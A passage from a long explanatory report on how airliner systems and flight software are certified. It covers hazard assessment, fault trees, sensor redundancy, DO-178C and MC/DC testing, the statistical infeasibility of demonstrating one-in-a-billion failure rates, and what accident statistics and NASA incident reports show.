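Most manufacturers show compliance by following two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754 describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 describes how to analyse their safety. The FAA accepts both documents but does not require manufacturers to use them.

The process starts with a **functional hazard assessment**, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. Engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it should not. *Safety expertise matters more than you might think* (Graydon, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft that can no longer slow down on the ground, with the crew aware of the problem. The crew would choose a suitable place to land and touch down as slowly and as lightly loaded as possible, but the condition still counts as catastrophic.

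The same fault can fall into different classes depending on what the function is for. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, assessed an experimental system that recognises which lamps are connected to an aircraft's computer. Failing to detect any lamps in the cabin lighting would not affect safety, because the emergency lights would be bright enough. The same failure in the emergency lighting would be hazardous.

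The rest of the process depends on this grading, which is a matter of expert judgment. Between major and catastrophic, rating a failure one class too low makes the allowed probability a hundred times higher and reduces the checking that the software receives. Boeing classified MCAS at this stage. The FAA wants engineers to do the assessment early and update it as the design develops, since a function that gains authority during development may belong in a more severe class.

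The assessment must also cover how the pilots will respond, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise the problem and that the response will not overload them, the manufacturer may treat the response as successful. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The current guidance also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew react late or not at all, and in 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise documentation of pilots' response times. But once a manufacturer receives credit for the pilot's response, the calculation assumes that the pilot never fails, so a design can meet a very strict limit by relying on an assumption that nobody has measured.

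Engineers then choose a design and check it with a **fault tree**. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two independent failures must both happen, they multiply the probabilities. If either would be enough, they add them.

In an FAA example, seven combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophe on a 2.5-hour flight. Their combined probability, averaged over the flight, is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit. Three of the seven still break the 2024 rule. One of them pairs a very rare failure with a hidden one that happens four times in a million hours and goes unchecked for 1,000 hours. The two are very unlikely to happen together, but the chance that the hidden failure is present can reach four in 1,000, which is four times the new maximum.

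After building the system, engineers repeat the analysis on the final design. They then combine the results for all the systems to check the aircraft as a whole.

### An example with one, two and three sensors

Suppose a function opens panels on top of the wing after landing, which reduces lift and helps the aircraft stop. It relies on a sensor that detects when the wheels touch the ground, and the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. Opening the panels in flight could be catastrophic, while failing to open them would lengthen the landing run. Assume that flights last one hour, that every sensor works at take-off, that the computer never fails, and that each sensor failure has the worse of its possible effects.

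With one sensor, the function misbehaves 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which just meets the limit for a major condition and leaves no allowance for failures elsewhere. A better sensor would not make the design acceptable for a catastrophic condition, because a single failure would still cause the catastrophe.

With **two sensors**, the computer opens the panels only if both report touchdown. The panels then open in flight only if both sensors fail on the same flight, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. But a failure of either sensor can now keep the panels closed after landing. This happens 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, twice as often as with one sensor. The FAA allows a factor of two at this limit, so the design can barely meet the limit for the major class. It suits a function that is more dangerous when it acts wrongly than when it fails to act.

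If three sensors vote, as the Trident's landing channels did, the function fails only when two of them fail on the same flight, which has a probability of 3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The probability is the same for opening in flight and for failing to open on the ground. Longer flights raise it because a broken sensor stays broken until landing. On a ten-hour flight it averages 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the most the FAA would normally accept as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

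| Design | Panels open in flight, per hour | Panels fail to open after landing, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻⁵ (major) | 10⁻⁵ (major) |
| Two compared sensors | 10⁻¹⁰ (catastrophic) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (major, barely) |
| Three voting sensors | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (catastrophic) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (catastrophic) |
| Three voting sensors, with 1% of failures shared | 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) |

The brackets give the most severe class that each figure would satisfy.

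Hidden failures can undo much of the gain. Suppose the part of the computer that compares the two sensors breaks unnoticed once in a million hours on average, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is broken can then reach one in 1,000. While it is broken, one bad sensor can open the panels in flight. The probability of this combination is up to 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. The hidden failure and the sensor each meet their limits in the 2024 rule, but the combination is ten times too likely for a catastrophic condition.

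The bottom row of the table includes common causes, which the multiplication leaves out. If one failure in 100 comes from something that affects all three sensors at once, such as ice or a mechanic's repeated mistake, the function fails 10⁻⁷ times per hour however many sensors the designers add. Voting does not help because the sensors all give the same wrong reading. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would require that fewer than one sensor failure in 10,000 have a shared cause, which is much harder to demonstrate than how often one sensor breaks. The FAA's rule is stricter than this arithmetic because it counts a shared cause as a single failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

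Graydon gives examples from real aircraft. On United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, debris from an engine disabled three hydraulic systems that were meant to back each other up. On a China Airlines Airbus A330 in 2020, all three main flight computers shut down at touchdown, because the same rudder movements caused each computer's two halves to disagree.

Engineers look for common causes of failure by examining each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, studying outside events such as bird strikes and lightning, and checking for shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Graydon points out that these checks rely heavily on checklists built from earlier accidents, so analysts can miss a danger that has not yet caused one.

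Engineers also disagree about whether the ban on single failures covers a single design mistake. Those who think it does want backup computers of different designs, as on the A320. Others doubt that different designs are always necessary or even helpful. According to Graydon, much of the evidence that might settle the question is confidential company data.

### Design assurance levels and software

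Failure rates describe parts that break, but software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present in every copy from the first flight, so multiplying failure rates cannot account for it. The FAA defines errors separately from failures for this reason. A complex computer system has too many states for engineers to test them all, as they can with a simple device, so manufacturers may instead show that they developed it as carefully as the harm it could cause requires. The FAA calls this development assurance.

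The class of the worst failure condition sets the design assurance level. Software is level A if its failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition, level B if the condition would be hazardous, level C if major, level D if minor, and level E if there would be no effect on safety. Luettig and colleagues assigned their lamp recognition system level A for emergency lighting and level D for cabin lighting.

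The software standard is DO-178C, issued in January 2012. It sets objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and testing the finished program, and lets developers choose how to meet them. According to Rushby, the previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. DO-178C kept this structure, with slightly different counts. Someone independent of the development team must check some of the objectives.

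Developers must also be able to trace requirements, code and tests to one another in both directions. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how this works at level A. Developers trace each system requirement to general software requirements, then to detailed ones, and then to code and tests. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement. Code without one counts against the developer even if it works correctly, because nobody has established why it is there or what it might do in unusual circumstances.

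The one objective that DO-178B added at level A was a demanding form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Each condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself. Suppose the wing panels should open if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are closed, or if the pilot pulls a lever. With three conditions there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

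| Wheels on ground | Throttles closed | Lever pulled | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open |

The top two tests differ only in the wheels, so they show that the wheels matter. The top and third tests show the same for the throttles, and the bottom two show it for the lever. The top two tests alone could satisfy a weaker criterion that only required the panels to open once and stay shut once, but they would not reveal that a programmer had forgotten the lever. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

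These methods check whether a program meets its requirements, but they are weaker at finding requirements that are wrong. According to Rushby, essentially all flight software failures in the available incident reports came from poor requirements, and none came from programming mistakes. Graydon likewise notes that the software in accidents has usually performed as specified, and that the specifications often mishandled faults. In one incident, a Boeing 777's software resumed using an accelerometer already known to be faulty.

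There is also a gap between the two halves of the process. The limits for failure conditions are probabilities, but the objectives for software are about correctness. A catastrophic condition must be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one, yet level A has almost the same objectives as level B, though with more independent checking. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, and answers with the idea that software might be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs:

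probability of failure ≤ probability that the software is imperfect × probability that imperfect software fails

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and require enough testing to show that it rarely fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the argument for safety depends on how likely the software is to be perfect. Rushby doubts that DO-178B makes imperfection as unlikely as one in a billion. Several incidents involved software that had flown far less than a billion hours, which suggests a failure rate of perhaps one in 10 million hours or worse. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft ensures that imperfect software fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, a failure rate of one in 10 million hours implies that the chance of imperfection at level A might be about one in 10,000.

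Rushby's figures are rough estimates, but they show why certification does not measure a system's reliability. Certification documents record what regulators required and what manufacturers did to comply. They do not establish that a system achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and testing cannot establish it beforehand because nobody can fly a billion hours before certification. The documents are good evidence that regulators demanded more as the possible harm increased, but weaker evidence that the systems were as reliable as the numbers imply.

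### Fixed standards and safety cases

A manufacturer can seek certification by following a standard such as DO-178C or by writing a **safety case**, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. A safety case sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Rushby argues that the two approaches are more alike than they look, because the committee that writes a standard is in effect building a general safety case for a whole class of systems. Unlike the manufacturer, though, the committee rarely writes down the argument.

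The MC/DC requirement ensures thorough testing, but it also has two less obvious effects. Because developers must write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests cover, the requirements must be about as detailed as the code, and any code the tests never reach becomes visible. DO-178B allows developers to propose another method if it serves the same purpose. A new method could test just as thoroughly without having these two effects, and a regulator with no record of the original reasoning might approve it.

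According to Rushby, standards reflect decades of experience and set a minimum that usually produces an adequately safe system. They suit airliners in particular, because airliners resemble each other. But standards are slow to accommodate new methods, and they can be too demanding in one area and too lenient in another without anyone noticing, because a developer only has to show that the evidence satisfies the standard.

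A safety case can fit an unusual system more closely than a standard can, and it may cost less because the manufacturer can skip work that does not make the system safer. But a manufacturer can also write a bad argument that nobody catches. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Reviewers of safety cases also lack the shared experience that builds up around a standard. Rushby would keep the standards and add an explicit argument for how their objectives make an aircraft safe.

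The FAA and NASA have worked on a more flexible alternative called the Overarching Properties. A manufacturer chooses its own evidence but must show that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect. Luettig and colleagues tried this on their lamp recognition system, which uses machine learning that the existing standards do not fully fit, and found several weaknesses in the case for the technology. Graydon also sees value in explicit arguments when a regulator and a developer disagree, since they may be making different assumptions about how a technology fails or whether past experience applies. Graydon sees no need for an explicit argument when they already share those assumptions.

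## Why testing cannot show a failure rate of one in a billion hours

Whether a manufacturer follows a standard or writes a safety case, it has to argue that each catastrophic failure condition will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The most direct evidence would come from running the system in realistic conditions and counting the failures. The time this would take can be calculated with simple statistics.

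### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). If engineers see no failure in that time, they can rule out high failure rates, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed. To rule out a rate of λ or worse with confidence C, they need the chance that such a system passes the test by luck to be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives the shortest test that is long enough:

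t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The numerator is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test must last about 3 billion hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 billion at 99%. The table applies the formula to the FAA's four probability limits, and its last two columns use 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% | One unit running non-stop | 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
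|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months | 2 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 1 week |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years | 2 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 200 years |

A manufacturer could test equipment to the limit for major conditions by running 100 units for about four months. For catastrophic conditions, even 5,000 aircraft would need two centuries at 95% confidence, or three at 99%, and they would be carrying passengers throughout the test. A single failure would raise the requirement at 95% confidence from 3.0 to 4.7 billion hours. The A320's test aircraft flew for about 1,200 hours before certification. If a system never failed in that time, those hours alone would support a claim that its failure rate is no higher than about one in 400 hours.

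Some systems act in separate trials, such as landings. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the **rule of three**. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. The rule works for any repeated task, including an AI agent's. The 10,000 safe automatic landings that Britain had recorded by 1962 could show, at best, a failure rate below about three in 10,000. Meeting the Air Registration Board's limit of one fatal failure in 10 million landings would have required about 30 million landings without a fatal failure.

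Engineers can test for more modest targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Supporting a failure probability of one in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size. But the test cases did not reflect the mix of demands the system would meet in operation, so assessors could not infer its reliability directly from the result. They considered the test alongside other evidence and accepted a claim of only one in 1,000, which proved sufficient when they re-examined the safety case for the whole plant.

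### Faster tests and reliability growth

Software can be given a failure rate even though a program makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input. Nobody knows when an input that triggers a hidden fault will next arrive, so software failures are as unpredictable to an observer as hardware failures, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the main ways of avoiding such long tests and concluded that none of them works for software that lives depend on. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly limit. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and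 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. One failure would not be enough to distinguish reliably between a system that meets the target and one ten times worse. Engineers would need to wait for three, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing faster than real time can help if a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day and just meets their target would fail after an average of 1.3 years of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, and engineers must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

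Developers can also predict reliability from the failures found during development. They repair each fault they find and record how the failure rate falls, then use a **reliability growth model**, which fits a curve to these rates and extends it to predict the program's future reliability. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

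These figures assume that the trend continues smoothly far beyond the data. Records from real systems also show that further testing brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood reports a command and control system for which a nearly 12-fold increase in testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

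A repair can also introduce a new fault, and earlier failures give no evidence about it. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free hours since the last repair. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if assessors have no other grounds for confidence, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only an even chance of running for the same time again. A program with 1,200 failure-free hours would have an even chance of lasting another 1,200, which a single airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would reach in about five months.

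### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers calculate very low failure rates for hardware by multiplying the rates of separate channels, as they did for the Trident's landing system. This does not work for copies of the same program. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too large for the system, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which did the same a few milliseconds later.

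The usual remedy is to have separate teams write programs from the same specification and take the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show that the failure rate then depends heavily on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. A system that runs the programs once a second would then have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

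A long test without joint failures does not show that programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and any two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate would be at least 300 times higher.

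The best-known experiment tested much less reliable programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail on the same input about once in two million. Butler and Finelli report that joint failures were much more common than that, and that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the finding, though some disputed the experiment's credibility. The experiment cannot show how strongly the failures of very reliable programs depend on each other, because such programs fail too rarely for anyone to observe enough joint failures.

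One reason programs fail together is that different teams make similar mistakes. According to Littlewood, programs would tend to fail together even if the teams worked entirely separately, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on 7% of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on seven inputs in 10,000 overall, as in the experiment. But two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.07², or about 5 inputs in 100,000, 100 times as often as independence predicts.

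Experiments have found that several versions of a program working together are more reliable than one alone, so Airbus had a good reason to use different programs on the A320. But engineers cannot know in advance how much more reliable the combination is. They would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

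If tests and models cannot establish such low failure rates, it is surprising that airliners seem to achieve them. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017), a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, explains this by arguing that regulators do not really derive an airliner's reliability from tests and calculations, even though certification documents present it that way. Instead, they look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will not make the new aircraft less reliable, and assume that it will be about as reliable as the old ones. Actuaries estimate risk in much the same way.

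This works because airliner designs change little from one generation to the next, so the record of earlier aircraft is still relevant to new ones. Stable designs also preserve the value of lessons from past failures. The rarest problems appear only after many flights, and the lessons are often specific to one design, so a radical redesign would make many of them useless. In the 1950s, for example, two de Havilland Comets broke up because stress had caused cracks at the corners of their rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Downer adds that manufacturers gave up commercial advantages to keep designs stable, waiting to adopt fly-by-wire and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades.

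Gradual learning matters more as reliability improves. In a later article, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that each tenfold improvement requires engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer, which tests are less likely to include. Downer also argues that no rule can fully enforce the habits behind the industry's record. For example, regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification to an old one, but they cannot define exactly what counts as light.

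Downer uses Concorde as an example of what happens when designers abandon the usual approach. It had a new kind of wing, flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed special heat-resistant alloys. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, which Downer considers at least ten times worse than conventional airliners. But a single crash cannot establish this, because one accident in 50,000 flights is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. Concorde's small fleet is a clearer example of how little anyone can learn about a design that flies rarely.

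Downer's theory fits the A320 less well, because airlines had no experience with software that could refuse pilots' commands. His argument is strongest for new airliners that closely resemble their predecessors and weakest where designers give software a new kind of authority.

Downer thinks the method transfers poorly to other technologies, and his main example is nuclear power. In 2011 the world had about 400 commercial reactors. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been at most a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactor designs also differ much more than airliners do, partly because manufacturers adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that the accidents had little relevance to other plants. Nuclear regulators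 therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only claim to do. Anyone who wanted a fundamentally different machine to be as reliable as an airliner would have to start learning almost from scratch. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic.

### Can confidence in the software replace testing?

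The even-chance result assumes that assessors know nothing about a system except how long it has run. In practice they also know who built it, how, and what the reviewers found. They can use **conservative Bayesian inference** to take this into account. They estimate the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure, make the most pessimistic assumption about everything else, and update their view as failure-free hours accumulate.

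Let θ be their initial probability that the software has no such fault. After t hours without a failure, the probability that it will fail in the next hour is at most about

(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(2.718 × t)

The worst case is a moderately unreliable program, because a very unreliable one would probably have failed already and a very reliable one is unlikely to fail in the next hour. With 90% initial confidence and 1,200 failure-free hours, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Lowering it to 10⁻⁹ would take 41 million hours, about a seventieth of the 3 billion that the basic formula requires but still too many to complete before certification. With 99.99% initial confidence, 37,000 hours would be enough, and a manufacturer could run those on test rigs.

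The method is more useful for long periods of operation. If assessors start out 90% confident that a function has no fatal faults, the chance that one will ever appear is at most 10%, however long the fleet flies. After any period without failures, the chance of a failure during the next period of the same length is below 3%, compared with 50% for assessors who start with no confidence. This gives regulators a reason to introduce a system on a few aircraft first, because those aircraft build up evidence before many more people depend on it. But the 10% applies to a single function. If an aircraft had 100 such functions and each independently had a 90% chance of being free of fatal faults, at least one function would almost certainly have a fatal fault. To be 90% confident in the whole set, assessors would need to be 99.9% confident in each function.

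Rigorous development might justify such confidence. It would supply 99.99% if Rushby's rough estimate of one imperfect program in 10,000 at level A is right. Defenders of the process can also point to certified software's clean crash record. The case for relying on the process has some force, because careful development catches many mistakes and independent experts can check that developers did the work.

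Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. The committee that wrote DO-178B concluded that the available methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors did not give enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement. There is little data on how reliable the software from a given process is, and an average would not show how reliable any one program is. By the rule of three, showing that a process produces a fatal fault in fewer than one program in 10,000 would take about 30,000 programs with no such fault. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would not reveal a mistake in the specification.

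Littlewood suggests a design that requires less confidence. A complex main system has a much simpler backup, perhaps simple enough for engineers to prove correct. If the backup might contain a fault, assume that it then always fails when the main system does:

probability that both fail ≤ probability that the main system fails × probability that the backup has a fault

If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a one-in-100 chance that the backup has a fault, the combination fails at most once in a million demands. This still assumes that whether the backup has a fault is unrelated to how often the main system fails, but that is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail on unrelated inputs. Something must also detect the failure and switch to the backup, and Downer points out that this part can disable the whole system by itself. Giving it a backup would require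 another switch.

These methods strengthen a safety argument before release, but they do not validate a rate of 10⁻⁹. Independent reviewers can check how a manufacturer developed the software, whether it meets its specification and how long it has run without failing, but not the initial confidence that supplies most of the final number. Raising that confidence from 90% to 99.99% cuts the required failure-free hours by a factor of more than 1,000. When regulators gave flight software authority on the basis of such a prediction, they relied heavily on expert judgment, and the first large body of evidence came from flights that carried passengers.

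## What accident rates and incident reports show after certification

Once an aircraft type carries passengers, people can count its failures instead of predicting them. Accident rates show whether aircraft with more automatic control have crashed less often, though automation may not be the reason. Incident records show how quickly manufacturers and regulators acted when an automatic system went wrong.

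### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats and sorts them into four generations by their cockpit and flight control technology. The rates below are ten-year averages per million flights, because a single year has too few accidents to give a reliable rate.

| Generation | Examples | Fatal accidents | Aircraft destroyed | Ten years ending |
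|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Comet, Trident, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | 4.48 | About 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Boeing 727, first 737s, Airbus A300 | 1.11 | 3.24 | About 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Later 737s, Boeing 757 and 767 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Airbus A320 and A330, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

The top two rows describe earlier decades than the bottom two, because Airbus stops calculating a rate when a generation makes fewer than a million flights a year. Air traffic control, weather forecasting and crew training all improved between those periods, so the fall from 2.45 to 0.04 cannot be due to the aircraft alone. The generations are also only a loose guide to automation. The Trident, which pioneered automatic landing, is in generation 1, and the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is in generation 3 because its main flight controls are still mechanical.

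Generation 4 aircraft, which are fly-by-wire, had less than a third of the fatal accident rate of generation 3 aircraft over the same ten years. Generation 4 aircraft made 59% of the 35.2 million flights in 2025 and had made more than 293 million flights in total by the end of that year.

#### Loss of control

Envelope protection should do most to prevent loss of control in flight, for example when a pilot stalls the aircraft. Loss of control accounted for about a third of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025, more than any other category. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents over each generation's whole life is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. In the ten years to 2025, generation 3 had about 0.06 of these accidents per million flights and generation 4 had none.

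Luck is unlikely to explain why generation 4 aircraft had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in those ten years. If they made about half of their 293 million flights in that period, they would have had roughly nine such accidents at generation 3's rate, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 1,000. By the rule of three, their true rate is probably below 0.02 per million flights.

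Fly-by-wire aircraft have crashed this way, though. Air France Flight 447, an A330, stalled into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, and AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320, stalled into the Java Sea in December 2014 and killed 162. In both cases a fault had put the aircraft into alternate law, in which the pilot can override the stall protection. Both crashes happened before the ten-year window, which begins in 2016. Another A320 crashed near Perpignan in 2008, killing seven people, while its crew were deliberately approaching a stall as a test. Ice had blocked two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, so the computers could not detect the stall. Airbus does not count this crash because it was an acceptance flight with no paying passengers.

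#### How much of the difference is due to fly-by-wire?

Airbus sells only fly-by-wire airliners and made the aircraft that flew 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025, so it has a commercial interest in crediting the technology. Compared with earlier generations, generation 4 aircraft are also younger on average, have newer engines and more often belong to airlines that can afford new aircraft.

Terrain warning systems, which alert the crew when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, can also reduce accidents. Over 20 years, the share of flights on aircraft with both these warnings and computerised navigation rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 94%. Generations 3 and 4 both have this equipment, so it explains much of the gap between them and the older jets but little of the gap between the two.

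Runway accidents allow a rough estimate of how much envelope protection reduces loss-of-control accidents, separate from other improvements. Envelope protection does little to keep an aircraft on the runway, yet generation 4 also has a 60% lower rate of fatal runway excursions than generation 3. Airbus credits technology for this too, but only 18% of the world fleet has its system for preventing overruns. If the whole 60% came from younger aircraft, richer airlines and better airports, and these reduced loss-of-control accidents equally, generation 4 would have 40% of generation 3's loss-of-control rate without envelope protection. Its actual rate is 9% of generation 3's, so protection would have removed more than three quarters of the remaining risk. The estimate is crude because fly-by-wire may also help pilots land accurately, and airlines that avoid overruns may not be equally good at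 avoiding stalls.

Loss rates vary even more by region than by aircraft generation. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that airlines in Western and Central Africa lost 11.6 jets per million departures from 2016 to 2025, compared with 0.19 in both North America and the Asia-Pacific region. The African figure is based on only six aircraft in about half a million departures, but the difference is about sixtyfold, whereas loss rates for generations 3 and 4 differ only about fourfold. Neither manufacturer publishes rates by both region and generation, which would show whether newer aircraft do better in the same places.

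Boeing lists accident rates by aircraft type. The 737 models introduced in the late 1990s, which have mechanical controls and no hard envelope limits, do the same work as the original A320 family, often for similar airlines. The 737s have had 0.08 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, and the A320 family has had 0.07. The rates for all destroyed aircraft are 0.16 for the 737s and 0.17 for the A320 family. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the A320, whose record includes its first ten years, when flying was more dangerous and crews were still learning the new controls. It still suggests that, at least between these two types, fly-by-wire has changed which accidents happen more than it has reduced their number.

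The figures also depend on how analysts classify accidents. Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if a system failure was the main cause, so figures meant to show the benefits of automation could leave out accidents caused by the automation itself. Boeing uses categories assigned by an industry and government team. It lists the 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people and was the only fatal accident in Eastern and Southern Africa from 2016 to 2025, as a system failure. Boeing lists no system failures among fatal accidents in the Asia-Pacific region, so the earlier MAX crash, Lion Air's in Indonesia, must be in a different category, almost certainly loss of control, even though the same software function contributed to both crashes. The overall fatal accident rate does not depend on these categories, and it also favours generation 4.

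#### The worldwide rate

The broadest recent count, from the airlines' trade association (IATA, 2026), is 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, including flights by propeller aircraft. That is 1.32 accidents per million flights, lower than the 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. Eight of the accidents were fatal and killed 394 people on board.

IATA also calculates a fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. An accident that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. This risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, even though the accident rate fell. One or two large crashes can change the measure a lot.

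Boeing counted 67 deaths on board for the same year. Much of the difference comes from Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing and Airbus leave it out until investigators have determined the cause. Generation 4's fatal accident rate corresponds to only about six accidents in ten years, so adding Flight 171 would raise it by roughly a sixth.

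### How a fault in service leads to a binding order

Most faults in automatic systems cause no accident, so regulators need other ways to find out about them. The US has several sources of information about these faults and a legal process for acting on it.

**Confidential reports.** In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood their clearance while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and their airliner hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood their clearance in a similar way and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million through its Aviation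 Safety Reporting System.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before its analysts share a report. Federal rules also bar the FAA from using a report as evidence for a penalty, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule can also avoid a fine or licence suspension by sending a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified, and the FAA can still record the violation.

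This arrangement encourages people to report, but it also affects what they report. Pilots have the strongest reason to file a report when they think they have broken a rule, for instance by flying at the wrong height. They gain less from describing a confusing automatic mode that caused no violation, and they cannot report an automation error they never noticed. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often something happens. A rise may mean that a problem is getting worse, or that a newspaper story has prompted more people to report it. The reports are better for discovering that a problem exists.

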